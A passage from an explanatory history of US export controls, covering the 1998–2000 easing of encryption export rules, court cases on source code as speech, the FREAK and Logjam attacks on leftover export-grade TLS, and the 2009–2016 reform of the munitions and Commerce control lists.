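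Companies used the same route. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had developed a 128-bit version of PGP from a published book, without technical help from Network Associates. A Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name. EFF also printed the full design of its DES machine in a book, so foreign researchers could build their own even if Commerce did not let them use the original.

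Open-source software, whose authors share the source code, made enforcement even harder. An American programmer could publish an operating system without encryption and programmers abroad could add it, so no exporter had to apply for a licence and the NSA had no product to review.

### Weak encryption at home

No law limited the encryption that Americans could use inside the United States, but the export rules limited it indirectly. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and many sold the exportable version of a product everywhere rather than develop a stronger one for domestic customers. Developing two versions would have cost more, the two would have had to work together, and foreign customers would have been reminded that their version was weaker.

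This mattered more as business moved online. The number of computers connected to the internet grew from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million four years later, Reinsch told the Senate Commerce Committee. If an American manufacturer with strong encryption exchanged designs with a Brazilian supplier who had only the 40-bit version, the connection could use only 40-bit encryption, and a thief who broke it would get the American company's designs.

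Estimates of the total cost were less reliable. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, put it at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, but that range included slower growth in other industries and indirect effects across the economy. The government also had an interest as a customer, because the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software and needed it to have good encryption.

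### What officials expected to lose

Barbara McNamara, who had succeeded Crowell as the NSA's deputy director, made the intelligence case to the Senate committee in June 1999. Much of the world's communication was still unencrypted, including that of terrorists, drug traffickers and weapons smugglers. Encryption had once required awkward hardware, but software was making it automatic. If American companies built strong encryption into the programs everyone used, these groups would get it without seeking it out. The NSA would then take longer to read their messages, if it could read them at all. Intelligence can be worthless if it arrives late. In 1942 the US Navy could prepare for the Japanese attack on Midway because codebreakers had read the plans in advance.

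On this view, the existence of 805 foreign products did not defeat the controls. McNamara said that foreign products were often less widely used, less secure and harder to use than advertised. Many also came from countries with their own export controls. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits, closing an exemption that dated from 1991. But Diffie and Landau point out that each member could still decide what to license, and that some had never restricted these exports. McNamara also wanted to keep the reviews because the NSA learned from them which products were leaving the country, who was buying them and why.

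Police had a different concern. James Robinson, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, warned that encryption could make wiretaps and search warrants useless even after a judge had approved them. Investigators had already found thousands of encrypted images in a child pornography case, and in a hacking case they never learned the full extent of the crime. British police had seized encrypted files listing a Northern Irish terrorist group's targets and managed to read them only after considerable effort. Robinson gave no count of failed investigations, but few criminals used encryption yet, so past cases were a poor guide to what would happen once it was widespread.

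Key recovery suited the police better than the NSA. A detective with a court order can ask a key holder for one suspect's key, but an agency that secretly scans foreign communications in bulk cannot. Diffie and Landau argue that as the government relied more on crime to justify its policy, its proposals moved towards what the police needed, and the intelligence agencies defended them less vigorously. Key recovery had limits even for the police, because the export rules did not require it in products sold in the United States. Freeh asked Congress to require it in those too in September 1997, but Vice President Al Gore said this was the FBI's view, not a change in the administration's policy.

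By 1999 the government was losing support in Congress for the controls. Senator John Kerry, a former prosecutor who sat on the Intelligence Committee, had hoped they would slow the spread of encryption and shape foreign demand. At the June hearing he said he had changed his mind, because strong products were increasingly available abroad and the United States could not control the market alone. He put a newspaper report of the George Washington University count into the record and co-sponsored the bill that McNamara had come to the hearing to oppose.

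## How encryption exports were freed and what stayed controlled

On September 16, 1999, three months after that Senate hearing, the Clinton administration announced that American companies would soon be able to export encryption of any strength to private buyers in nearly every country. The rule, which took effect on January 14, 2000, let most exporters replace individual licences with a one-time review and regular reports. It kept strong encryption on the Commerce Control List, where it remains in 2026.

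| Date of rule | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 22, 1998 | Banks and other financial institutions in listed countries can buy encryption of any key length without an individual licence |
| December 31, 1998 | Insurers, health organisations and online merchants in listed countries get similar treatment, and most products up to 56 bits no longer need a licence |
| January 14, 2000 | Private buyers almost everywhere can buy encryption of any key length after a review, and governments can buy "retail" products |
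| October 19, 2000 | Companies can ship to any buyer in the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they have requested a review |

### Relief for one industry at a time

The administration first eased the rules for buyers it considered safe. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let companies sell encryption of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in listed countries, even without key recovery. A bank could use the product with its customers, but the customers could not use it to communicate with each other.

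Vice President Al Gore had announced further relief six days earlier, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998). Insurers, health organisations and online merchants would get similar treatment, but not drug makers or biochemical companies. American companies could also send encryption of any strength to their own subsidiaries, except in seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Updates Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1998) describes the rule that carried out these promises at the end of December.

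By 1999 an exporter had to check the destination, the customer's industry, the key length and whether a third party could recover the data. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said this complexity led to mistakes and security risks.

In 1998 the administration promised to review its encryption policy within a year, and it announced a new policy on the anniversary of that promise. The new policy, described in the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), was based on a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a continuing government check on sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

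### The rule of January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) required an American company to submit a public web browser or a high-capacity telephone network router with 128-bit encryption for technical review before selling it abroad. The company had to describe every encryption algorithm and key length, what the product did to data before and after encrypting it, and how the design stopped users from altering the encryption. It sent one copy to the Commerce Department and another to the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland.

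A company that heard nothing within 30 days of filing a complete request could start selling to private buyers. The bureau could suspend that right if it needed more information. Reviews often took two months or more, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* (2000). A company that later lengthened a product's keys and changed nothing else only had to certify this in a letter.

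The review also determined whether a product was "retail", a category that companies could sell to foreign governments as well as private buyers. A retail product had to be generally available to the public, for example in shops or through large-volume online sales. It also had to meet four other conditions:

- users could not easily change the encryption;
- installation and use did not require substantial support from the supplier;
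- the maker had not customised the encryption for a particular buyer;
- the product was not network infrastructure, such as a high-end router.

The browser would qualify, so the company could sell it to a German ministry without a licence. The company would need a licence to sell the ministry the router, which would not qualify, though officials might look favourably on civil uses such as pensions or taxes.

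The rule did not treat telecommunications companies, banks, broadcasters, schools or civilian hospitals as government buyers, so the company could sell the router to a state-owned telephone company without a licence. But the telephone company could not use the router to run a private network for a ministry without a licence. Diffie and Landau report that the line between government and private buyers caused continuing friction. They also point out that national communications systems were the main target of American interception, which explains why infrastructure products could not count as retail.

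Exporters still needed a licence to sell products with an "open cryptographic interface" to nearly all foreign buyers. Such an interface lets customers add their own encryption without the maker's help, so reviewing the original product would reveal little about the encryption they eventually used.

The rule treated published source code more generously. A programmer could post it online without a review if she sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time of posting, which she could do by email. If someone in Iran then downloaded the code, the posting alone did not count as knowingly exporting it there. Foreign companies could build products from the code without submitting them for American review. These terms applied to code that others could use commercially without paying a royalty. Published code that required a royalty also needed no review, but its exporter might have to report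 on foreign products made with it.

For many other exports, companies had to report twice a year who had received the product and how many copies were sent. They did not have to report free downloads, retail sales to individual consumers or products with keys of 64 bits or less. Hamre said the government wanted to know which products were in use abroad so that it could develop tools to deal with them.

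The rule did not open exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Separate embargoes covered Serbia and the parts of Afghanistan under Taliban control.

For the other countries, the rule decontrolled only weaker encryption, chiefly 56-bit products and mass-market ones up to 64 bits, in line with the December 1998 Wassenaar agreement. Stronger products stayed under the same control entries, and companies exported them under a licence exception called ENC. The government could therefore keep reviewing products and change the conditions later.

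In October 2000 the Department of Commerce (2000) removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for exports to the European Union, Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. The main exception was for "cryptanalytic" products, or tools for breaking codes. The department also made some encryption parts and software eligible for the *de minimis* rule, and it ended reviews for products such as cameras and phones whose only controlled feature was short-range wireless encryption.

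The changes reduced licensing but did not end it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) counted 1,094 encryption licence applications in fiscal 2000, 37% fewer than the year before. Officials approved 842, denied nine and returned the rest without a decision. Between January and September 2000, they reviewed 1,077 products with keys longer than 64 bits and classified 65% as retail.

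Big companies welcomed the rule, but small developers had less reason to. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told the *Washington Post* that the rule's message was "Don't try this at home" (Schwartz, 2000, *U.S. Eases Encryption Export Rules*).

### What the courts held about code as speech

Three Americans had argued in court that the controls on source code violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

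Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a diskette containing source code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book but classified the diskette as a munition. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's challenge, holding that courts could not review what the President put on the munitions list. He assumed the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating it for what it could do on a computer rather than for the ideas it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because control over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department.

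Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. She later held that both the State Department's rules and the Commerce rules that replaced them were unconstitutional because they required the government's permission before publication. Her order against the Commerce rules did not take effect while the government appealed, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*.

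On May 6, 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but also saw merit in the dissent, as the Internet Library notes.

The government asked for a rehearing in June 1999. On September 30, Chief Judge Procter Hug ordered one before a larger panel in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the May opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. The rehearing never took place, because the January 2000 rule replaced the regulations in dispute. In 2003, a district judge dismissed the rest of the case because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

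Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce told him that he could export a printed chapter containing code but might need a licence for the electronic version. Judge James Gwin ruled against him in July 1998, reasoning that source code mainly makes a computer perform a task. The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It left the controls in place and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new rule.

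The Sixth Circuit's ruling therefore stood as appellate precedent that code can be speech, while the Ninth Circuit's ruling against the controls did not stand. None of the cases settled how far the government could restrict electronic source code, and they were even less useful to companies selling finished products, which usually contained object code.

### The SAFE and PROTECT bills

The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, a House bill, would have loosened the controls by law. Its main sponsors were Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. It had 257 co-sponsors, well over half of the House's 435 members but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if everyone voted.

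Five committees had approved versions of SAFE by July 23, 1999. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations versions loosened the controls. The Armed Services and Intelligence versions instead gave the President more power to restrict exports. The House Rules Committee had to decide which version would reach the floor, but it took no action.

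In the Senate, John McCain and colleagues from both parties introduced the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act. It would have freed products up to 64 bits immediately and stronger ones for certain approved buyers, such as publicly traded companies. Products using the government's planned 128-bit standard would have become exportable by January 2002. The Commerce Committee approved the bill on June 23, but it went no further.

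The Defense Department objected to the bills mainly because it would lose information about exports. At the September announcement, recorded in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre said both bills would have removed meaningful product reviews and reports on where exports had gone, and that the department would ask for a veto of SAFE. The January rule allowed 128-bit exports to the general public about two years before PROTECT would have, but kept the reviews and reports Hamre wanted.

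Lofgren told Schwartz that the rule had achieved much of what SAFE's supporters wanted, and that pushing the bill further would be a mistake.

### Why the administration changed its policy

Hamre and Attorney General Janet Reno both refused to call the change a relaxation, though Reno also said in her prepared remarks that it "substantially relaxes export controls". Hamre denied that companies had forced the decision and said the national security agencies had written the first draft. He said sales to governments still needed licences "because we insisted on it".

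Some evidence supports his account. The Defense Department sent 95% of its communications over public infrastructure and wanted strong encryption in the commercial software it bought. But the department had needed this for years while still supporting strict controls. That need helps explain why officials could accept the new policy, but not why they adopted it in 1999.

The *Bernstein* ruling was still in force when the administration announced the policy, and the court withdrew the ruling two weeks later. A lawyer predicted in FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) that the ruling would force a rethink of the controls if it survived. The ruling covered only source code, so it cannot explain why the administration freed browsers and other finished products, but it may better explain the treatment of published code. According to the Department of Commerce's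 *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), the final rule loosened controls on source code more than the September announcement had promised. An earlier draft had left out the exemption for published code, and industry and privacy groups had criticised the omission.

Diffie and Landau consider it relevant that Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. He was in the area around the time of the announcement. But *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (McCullagh, 1999) noted that technology executives cared more about internet taxes and liability for the Year 2000 bug. Reno could recall only about two meetings with Gore on the policy. The election may have made the change more attractive, but there is little evidence that it caused the change.

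European governments influenced the easing of October 2000 more clearly than the original decision of September 1999. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and other partners. The EU's Council of Ministers announced this change in June, the White House responded on July 17, and the October rule followed. American officials had previously maintained that foreign governments' decisions would not drive US policy, according to WilmerHale. The EU change came too late to explain the 1999 decision, although officials may have expected it.

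Pressure from Congress and industry fits the 1999 dates better. More than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy in March 1998 to lobby against the controls, and officials held months of talks with the group and with large computer makers. Reno was still warning Congress about commercial encryption in July 1999, the month in which the last committees finished work on SAFE. Two months later she accepted a policy that she said would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption. The Justice and Defense departments both endorsed the new strategy, which *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999) presented to the President.

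McCullagh doubted that the threat of a House vote was enough by itself, because opponents could block a bill in the Senate and Clinton could veto it. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the administration had promised a review by September. But even a veto that Congress failed to override would have set Clinton against a majority of the House and much of the technology industry. By changing the rule itself, the administration avoided that conflict and decided which controls to keep.

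The most likely explanation is therefore that the Defense Department agreed to give up the old licensing system, which pressure from companies and Congress had made hard to defend, in return for reviews, reports and licences for sales to government buyers. Police got less than the Defense Department did. The administration proposed a bill to keep decryption methods secret in court and give $80 million over four years to an FBI technical centre, but nobody introduced it in that Congress.

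The administration could make this bargain without a vote in Congress because no statute required the encryption controls, as one did for satellites. The 1979 export law had lapsed in 1994, and Clinton was maintaining the regulations under emergency powers. The bureau issued the January rule without first publishing a proposal for comment. A later president could restore the controls in the same way, so some privacy groups kept asking Congress to write the new policy into law.

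### What stayed controlled

The government kept the main encryption entries on the Commerce list and reduced the paperwork around them. In 2008 it removed the licence exception for key-recovery products, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called obsolete.

In June 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2010) replaced the 30-day review for many less sensitive products with a company registration and an annual report. It also added a note to the control list excluding many products that contain encryption but have another main purpose. In 2016 BIS dropped the registration requirement. In 2021 it ended annual reports for most mass-market products and stopped requiring email notification for published source code, except where the code used non-standard encryption.

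The rules in 2026 treat products roughly as follows:

| Product | What the exporter usually has to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phone, laptop or consumer app | Classify it as a mass-market product, usually with no report |
| Less sensitive business product | Classify it and list it in an annual report |
| Certain chips, toolkits and products with non-standard encryption | Ask BIS to classify it, then wait 30 days before using the exception for most destinations |
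| High-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code and other sensitive products | Ask BIS to classify it, report many sales twice a year, and obtain licences for many government buyers |
| Published source code | Nothing if it uses standard encryption |

Iraq, Libya and Sudan have since left the list of state sponsors of terrorism, but other embargoes and sanctions can still block a sale. BIS can also use the surviving entries to bring back licence requirements. It did this in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, for most encryption exports to Russia, including many mass-market products.

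### Weak encryption that outlived the export rules

To meet the export rules of the 1990s, software makers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into SSL, the system that protected web connections, and its successor, TLS. A browser and a secure website begin a connection by agreeing on which encryption to use, and the export options limited the public keys in this exchange to 512 bits. Public keys need to be much longer than the 40-bit or 56-bit keys that encrypt the messages, because attackers can break a public key faster than by trying every possible key.

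After 2000, companies no longer needed the export options, but many servers still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK, which worked in four steps:

1. An attacker between the browser and the website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption.
2. The server replied with a 512-bit key. Because of a software bug, vulnerable browsers accepted it even though they had not asked for it.
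3. The attacker factored the key, meaning that he found the two prime numbers multiplied together to make it.
4. He could then read or alter the connection. Many servers used the same temporary key for hours or days, so he could do the factoring in advance.

In August 1999, the month before the White House announcement, a research team factored a 512-bit number using about 300 computers over several months. By 2015, this took hours and cost roughly $100 in rented computing power. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of websites with browser-trusted certificates accepted the weak keys, as did 26.3% of all servers offering secure web connections. The NSA's website was among those affected.

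Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) described a related attack called Logjam. It exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so browsers without the FREAK bug were also vulnerable. It targeted Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which a browser and a server create a shared secret using a large prime number. Most of the work needed to break an exchange depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable.

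These figures count servers that were vulnerable, not servers that were attacked. Browser makers and website operators removed the weak options after the disclosures, but the flaws had already exposed people in the United States and abroad to the effects of an export restriction that had ended 15 years earlier.

### What happened to intelligence and police work

The attacks of September 11, 2001 were the first test of the warnings. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption afterward, but the Bush administration did not support him and he dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks.

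The predicted harm to police work was slow to appear. The federal courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps, including cases in which investigators encountered encryption. The report for 2012 was the first to record cases in which encryption stopped investigators from reading the messages, and it listed four. The figures understate the problem, because police may not seek a wiretap on a service whose messages they know they can't read.

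Encryption became a greater obstacle once it was automatic, as Barbara McNamara had predicted in 1999. Apple strengthened default encryption on its phones in 2014, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages. By the 2017 report, investigators could not decipher most of the encrypted wiretaps they recorded. The FBI's evidence on locked phones was less reliable. The bureau had claimed it could not open almost 7,800 phones in one year, but admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

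It is hard to say how much of this harm the rollback caused. As the National Research Council had argued in 1996, export controls could hold back products but not knowledge. In October 2000, the US government chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers as its new encryption standard.

The effect on the NSA is even harder to measure, because most of the evidence is secret. In 1999 Hamre said the agencies would need substantial investment in new tools. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that, among other things, influenced the design of commercial products to make them easier to exploit. Adrian and colleagues also calculated that a government could afford to break one widely used 1,024-bit prime, which would let it passively read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure sites. They thought the leaked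 documents were consistent with the NSA having done so, but could not prove it.

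## How the 2009–2016 reform redrew the control lists

The Export Control Reform Initiative, which President Barack Obama began in August 2009, applied a single method to nearly the whole munitions list, whereas the satellite and encryption rollbacks each dealt with one technology. By the end of 2016, officials had rewritten 18 of the munitions list's 21 categories and moved many military parts to the Commerce list. Most of those parts still needed a licence, but the new rules made sales to close allies easier and kept the arms embargo on China.

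### The security case for a shorter list

Defense Secretary Robert Gates set out the plan on April 20, 2010, to a business group that had supported reform since the early 1990s. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) argued that a long control list weakens security because officials spend their time on trivial items. He had learned this at the CIA in 1982, when his job included tracking illegal transfers of American technology. The list was too long for his staff to monitor, and they were tracking products that anyone could buy at the electronics chain Radio Shack.

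By 2010 the government was reviewing tens of thousands of applications a year for exports to European Union and NATO countries, and approving well over 95% of them. An ally that had bought an F-16 fighter with American approval still needed separate approval for its latches, wires and lug nuts. Gates also described a British C-17 transport aircraft that sat disabled in Australia for hours, even though the part it needed was available, because the Australians had to ask for US permission before repairing it.

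Dividing the work between departments caused other problems. One exporter shipped a carbon composite used in the nose cones of intercontinental missiles without a licence, then escaped prosecution by showing that two agencies had issued contradictory rulings. A dispute over which agency was responsible delayed new screening equipment for airports.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviews are useless, since reviewers can attach conditions and some exporters may never apply for a sale they expect officials to refuse. But it does show that licensing staff were spending much of their time on sales to friendly countries. Gates wanted them to concentrate on the rest, with "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". He proposed four changes:

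- one agency to license both munitions and dual-use goods;
- one control list, with tiers so that an item could move to a lower level of control as it became less sensitive;
- one agency to coordinate enforcement;
- one computer system to handle applications and screen buyers.

Officials planned to carry out the reform in three phases. The President could order most of the first two himself, although moving items off the munitions list required notice to Congress. Merging the agencies in the third phase required a new law, which Gates hoped Obama could sign that year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration concentrated on the lists and made no specific proposal for the single licensing agency.

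### Describing items by what they can do

The old munitions list relied on broad descriptions and on the designer's purpose. It covered articles "specifically designed, modified, or adapted" for military use, along with their parts. Inspecting a product does not always reveal its designer's purpose, and a part can have a military purpose without being important.

The reformers wanted a "positive list", which names items by measurable features, such as the telescope width that now separates military imaging satellites from commercial ones. Teams led by the Defense Department gave each munitions category the same kind of review that satellites received, to decide which items gave enough military or intelligence advantage to stay under State Department control. Officials called the resulting boundary a "bright line".

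They had also planned to sort items on both lists into three tiers of sensitivity. They postponed this, reportedly because they would have had to assign a tier to every munitions item before publishing any revised category.

A positive list works better for whole products than for parts. In its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), the first of its final reform rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security called it "physically impossible" to list every part ever designed for every American and foreign military item. In June 2012, it had asked the public whether its own control list could at least name the parts that mattered. Only four commenters replied, and two stressed how difficult this would be.

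State therefore named many of the parts it wanted to keep, and Commerce took over most of the catch-all controls for the rest. In October 2013 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) also tried to clarify the wording of the Commerce list, but only where this didn't require changing lists agreed with other governments.

The reform also gave BIS a faster way to add controls. Since April 2012, BIS has been able to put an unlisted technology that could provide a significant military or intelligence advantage in a temporary series called 0Y521. The control lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or creates a permanent entry. BIS can extend it for up to two more years if the United States has asked its multilateral partners to control the technology too, and for longer if the head of the bureau finds that national security or foreign policy requires it.

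### The "specially designed" test

Commerce's catch-all controls depended on the phrase "specially designed", which its rules had defined only for missile technology. Some companies treated any small change made for a controlled product as special design. Others thought a modified part was not controlled if any aspect of its performance matched that of an uncontrolled part. Two commenters cited the minutes of a 1975 meeting of the Western embargo committee to support their reading.

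The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a test that would lead different people to the same result when they applied it to the same facts. It proposed one definition in July 2011 and another in June 2012, then issued the final version in April 2013. The State Department adopted a similar definition for munitions.

The test works by "catch and release". Its first step catches an item that meets either of these conditions:

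- its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in a control entry;
- it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with something described on either control list.

The second condition is deliberately broad and catches a fighter's lug nuts as well as its radar components. The second step then releases a part or similar item if any one of six conditions applies:

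1. The government has formally determined that it is not specially designed. A company can ask for this ruling, but Commerce, State and Defense must all agree.
2. It is a fastener or another piece of simple hardware named in the rule, such as a washer, spring or wire, whatever its shape or size.
3. It has the same function and performance as a part already in production for an uncontrolled product, and differs in form only as far as necessary to fit.
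4. Its developer knew that it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled products.
5. Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developer knew that it would go into uncontrolled products, or into a mixture of these and products controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

For the third and fourth conditions, a product controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons counts as uncontrolled.

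Under the third condition, even a part originally designed for a fighter jet can be released from control once an equivalent part is in production for an ordinary civilian product.

The last three conditions depend on what the developer knew, and the exporter must have documents from the time of development to prove it. Later sales do not matter, so a pump designed for both airliners and fighters stays free of the control even if air forces buy nearly every unit.

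The reform therefore kept design intent in the test, but companies now had to prove it. BIS acknowledged that this was stricter than many companies had expected and could require them to treat more items as controlled. BIS also applied the definition across the whole Commerce list, rejecting requests to try it first on former munitions.

### Military parts under Commerce

Commerce created the 600 series to hold the military items it was receiving. The name comes from the third character of each control number. In 9A610, the entry for military aircraft, the 6 marks a military item and the 10 matches the aircraft category on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list. One commenter proposed calling the series the "Commerce Munitions List", but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not want to imply that it was creating a third list.

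In each entry, paragraphs *a* to *w* cover items that BIS names individually, paragraph *x* covers any other part specially designed for those items or for related munitions, and paragraph *y* lists minor parts. BIS could put hoses for military vehicles in *y*, for example, but it did not consider every hose made for a military aircraft minor.

Most items in the series need a licence for export to every country except Canada. Parts in *y* generally need one only for countries subject to anti-terrorism controls, but BIS also required one for China.

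The rules for foreign products changed more. In July 2011, BIS proposed to control any foreign product if 600 series parts made up more than 10% of its value. Fourteen commenters called this too complex, because other Commerce items had a 25% limit. BIS then adopted a 25% limit for most destinations and a zero limit for countries under a US arms embargo.

Some commenters objected that foreign manufacturers choose their suppliers early and design for the strictest limit, so a zero threshold would still encourage them to avoid American parts. BIS replied that State's see-through rule already amounted to a zero threshold for every destination, so the new rules would reduce that incentive for most sales.

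BIS kept some other features of the munitions system. It notifies Congress before approving sales of major military equipment above $25 million to close partners or $14 million to other countries. Exporters have to report nearly every 600 series shipment electronically, whatever its value. But a company that makes only these parts no longer has to register with State or pay its yearly fee.

### The exception for close allies

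Transferring a part to Commerce would not help allies much if each sale still needed an individual licence, so the administration created an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed it in *Export Control Modernization* (2010) and made it final on June 16, 2011, in *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011).

The Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception at first covered dual-use goods. Commerce Secretary Gary Locke estimated that it would end the need for licences in nearly 3,000 types of transaction a year, affecting about $1.4 billion in goods and technology, according to *USG Announces New Export Control License Exception, Strategic Trade Authorization*, a summary by the law firm Poblete Tamargo. Exporters could use the full exception for 36 countries, which were NATO partners and members of all four multilateral control regimes.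 Another eight countries could receive a narrower range of goods.

When BIS extended the exception to the 600 series in 2013, it left out the group of eight and added conditions:

- **Recipients:** Everyone who receives the part must be in one of the 36 countries or the United States, and any individual recipient must be a national of one of them.
- **Final use:** The part must ultimately be for the armed forces, police or a similar agency of one of those governments, or for someone in the United States. A private company may receive it to build or repair equipment for such a user.
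- **Earlier approval:** State or Commerce must have approved each foreign party on a previous licence, though it need not have been for the same part.
- **Written undertakings:** The exporter must tell the buyer the part's control number, and the buyer must accept the restrictions in writing. A private buyer must also agree to American inspections.

Complete military aircraft qualify only after Commerce, State and Defense agree to include them, and some aircraft and engine technology does not qualify at all.

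Companies complained that they could not check whether a customer had appeared on an earlier licence, because only the government had the records. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law barred it from publishing those records unless disclosure was in the national interest, and that willing buyers could tell the exporter. A first-time customer would still need a licence. The exception saved the most time for established military suppliers, and officials still received a record of each shipment.

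### A bolt and a wing rib

Suppose an American company makes two parts for the F-16's wing. One is a steel bolt of an unusual length, and the other is a rib, part of the frame that gives the wing its shape. The company designed both specifically for the F-16, and neither has a civilian use.

Before October 15, 2013, both parts were classified as munitions. A standard bolt in normal commercial use on civilian aircraft would have been exempt, but this one was not. The company needed State's approval to sell either part to the Dutch air force, even though the United States had already approved the sale of the fighters. Under the arms embargo, State would have refused exports of either part to China.

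Under the new rules, the company first classifies the bolt. The first step of the "specially designed" test catches it because it is for use in a fighter on the munitions list. The second step releases it because it is a bolt, and its unusual length makes no difference. Unless another entry on the control list describes the bolt, it is classified as EAR99 and the company can export it to the Netherlands without a licence.

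The company first checks the rib against State's revised list. State kept parts specially designed for certain advanced aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35, but not ordinary structural parts for the F-16. The company then applies the test. The rib is for use in a fighter, so it meets the first step. It is not a fastener, no equivalent is in production for a civilian aircraft, and, according to the company's own records, engineers developed it only for the F-16. There is also no government ruling in its favour, so the rib falls under paragraph *x* of 9A610.

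The rib therefore needs a licence for the Netherlands, but the company can use Strategic Trade Authorization instead if the Dutch air force has appeared on an earlier licence and gives the required written statement. The company can also send the rib to a Dutch contractor that repairs the air force's planes. If it knows the contractor will put the rib into an aircraft for Brazil's air force, it normally needs a licence, because Brazil is not one of the 36 countries.

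The company would need a licence to export the rib to China, which BIS would refuse under State's embargo policy. A foreign manufacturer could not avoid this by building the rib into its own aircraft, because of the zero threshold.

| Part and rules | Sale to the Dutch air force | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt, old rules | State approval needed | Refused |
| Bolt, new rules | No licence | No licence for most civilian buyers |
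| Wing rib, old rules | State approval needed | Refused |
| Wing rib, new rules | No individual licence if the exception's conditions apply | Refused |

The reform thus decontrolled the bolt, even for ordinary buyers in China, but only transferred the rib.

### Why officials chose transfer over decontrol

Some commenters wanted BIS to treat parts like the rib more like the bolt, restricting them only through embargoes and checks on dangerous users and uses. BIS refused because it considered these parts inherently military.

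It also had to keep international commitments, because nearly everything moving to the 600 series was on the Wassenaar munitions list, which has its own catch-all entries.

Another reason was practical. Nobody could list all the parts that the old catch-alls covered, so the government could not know exactly which ones it would free from control by deleting the catch-alls.

Transfer also achieved much of what Gates had asked for. The 25% rule and the exception for allies meant that the Dutch air force could get its wing rib faster and licensing officers had fewer routine sales to review. The main additional effect of decontrol would have been to open sales to countries outside the close-partner group, and Gates had not been concerned with those sales.

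Having the Pentagon lead the reform also helped to answer the old charge of putting trade first, because, as Gates said, the Defense Department in principle represented security in the licensing system while Commerce represented business. *Gates Pushes Arms Export Fixes* (2010), a Military.com article, described his call for new legislation as a major departure from the department's past efforts. According to Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*, Gates himself thought the new element was broad support across the government, including from Locke and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton.

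Gates expected opponents to say that a shorter list would help hostile states get weapons technology. He answered that officials could examine the dangerous cases more closely, and that the government would keep its power to impose sanctions on any country.

The rules on China supported that answer. Bureau of Industry and Security officials deferred to State's embargo policy for the 600 series. A commenter asked them to require licences for minor parts going to China only if the parts were for military use. They refused, reasoning that a part made for military equipment presumably has a military use. The administration could therefore tell Congress that almost everything it was moving remained under the embargo. It is hard to measure how many opponents this persuaded, but a bar on China had already helped the 2009 satellite bill pass the House.

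### From proposal to final rule

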